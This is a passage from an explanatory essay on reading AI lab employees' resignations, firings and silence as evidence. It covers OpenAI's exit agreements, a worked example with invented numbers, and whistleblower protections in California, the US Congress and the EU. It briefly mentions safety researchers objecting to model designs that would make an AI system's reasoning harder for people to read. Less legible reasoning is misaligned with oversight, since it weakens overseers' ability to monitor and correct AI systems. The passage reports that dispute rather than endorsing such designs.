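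Rivalry also complicates testimony. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, who runs the competing lab xAI. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying directly to employees. Markov was by then a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI had countersued Musk that week, claiming he was trying to slow down its business for his own benefit. A job at a competitor gives a witness a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't make him wrong, and people who object to one lab's conduct will naturally move to a lab they think is better. An allegation about what an executive knew can be checked against documents, regardless of who makes it.

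Some people leave because they are fired. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI told the Journal that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and were not fired "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They had argued internally against new model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder for people to read, and OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that models need to stay readable.

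The available accounts don't settle why OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Balesni and Korbak say managers cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, but OpenAI says this was not the only reason. Wang says the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once, and OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons are weak and probably a pretext.

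For a forecaster, the three firings are a single event with one cause. They are ordinary discipline if OpenAI's account is right, and are themselves misconduct if the researchers are right. The misconduct claim could be checked, because a court could order OpenAI to produce the written explanation that the three say they never received.

### What silence meant at OpenAI

Until May 2024, outsiders had no way of knowing that the silence of former OpenAI staff was no reason for reassurance. Willison (2024) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the company's exit agreement. It barred people who signed from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose shares they had already earned.

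Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance that a lab is crooked at 20%. If staff can speak freely, 30% of clean labs and 10% of crooked ones go a year without a safety complaint, so a year of silence should lower the estimate to 8%. Under a threat like the one imagined above, 93% of clean labs and 82% of crooked ones stay quiet, so silence should lower it only to 18%. An observer who did not know about the agreements would still lower it to 8%.

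OpenAI pressed departing employees hard to sign exit documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that two sets of these documents expired after seven days, although the original contract had allowed 60 days, according to Mowshowitz. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and warned that it could prevent him from selling them. OpenAI was not yet publicly traded, so staff needed company-approved sales to turn their shares into cash.

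Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested (already earned) shares and that he had not known about the clause. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some of the leaked documents with such provisions carried his signature, though this does not prove that he had read every clause. OpenAI's defence that it never carried out the threat does not help in interpreting former employees' silence, because people who believe a threat will stay quiet even if it is never carried out.

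On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it released most of them from the ban on criticism. The exception was anyone whose agreement also barred the company from criticising them. Mowshowitz suggests that senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so the silence of the best-informed leavers may still be the weakest evidence of how the lab behaved. He also doubted that the release was legally binding, since OpenAI offered it without a new contract, and noted that it did not mention the company's control over share sales.

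Some people have proposed posting a dated statement that they are under no secret agreement, and deleting it if they ever sign one. Deleting it would warn others in a way that an agreement could not easily prevent. However, few outsiders would think to check, and a statement that someone forgot to update would also look like a warning.

Silence at OpenAI should be more informative now than in 2023, but staff still face other pressures not to speak. Korbak told the Journal that since the firings his former colleagues have been afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case in which OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that, whatever the truth, almost nobody can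 prove retaliation in such a case, and the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

### Legal protection in late 2026

California law now gives AI employees a way to complain without resigning. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and notify staff of their rights every year. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, a threshold Sayidali and colleagues think is too high. They point out that it is unclear whether existing US law would have protected an employee who warned the government about the Hugging Face break-in beforehand.

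The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to rush it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

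The European Union is further along in protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act. Its general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers has covered these reports since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work with AI providers can also report breaches in any EU language through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and can remain anonymous when answering follow-up questions.

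Better reporting channels could make public resignations weaker evidence of misconduct. An employee with proof of a broken rule could report it and keep her job, so the people who still resign in public would more often be those who disagree with the lab's strategy. From 2027 California's Attorney General must publish yearly figures on reports by AI employees, which could in principle show whether this is happening. But the figures will be anonymised and combined, so outsiders won't be able to compare the reports from a particular lab with the departures from it.
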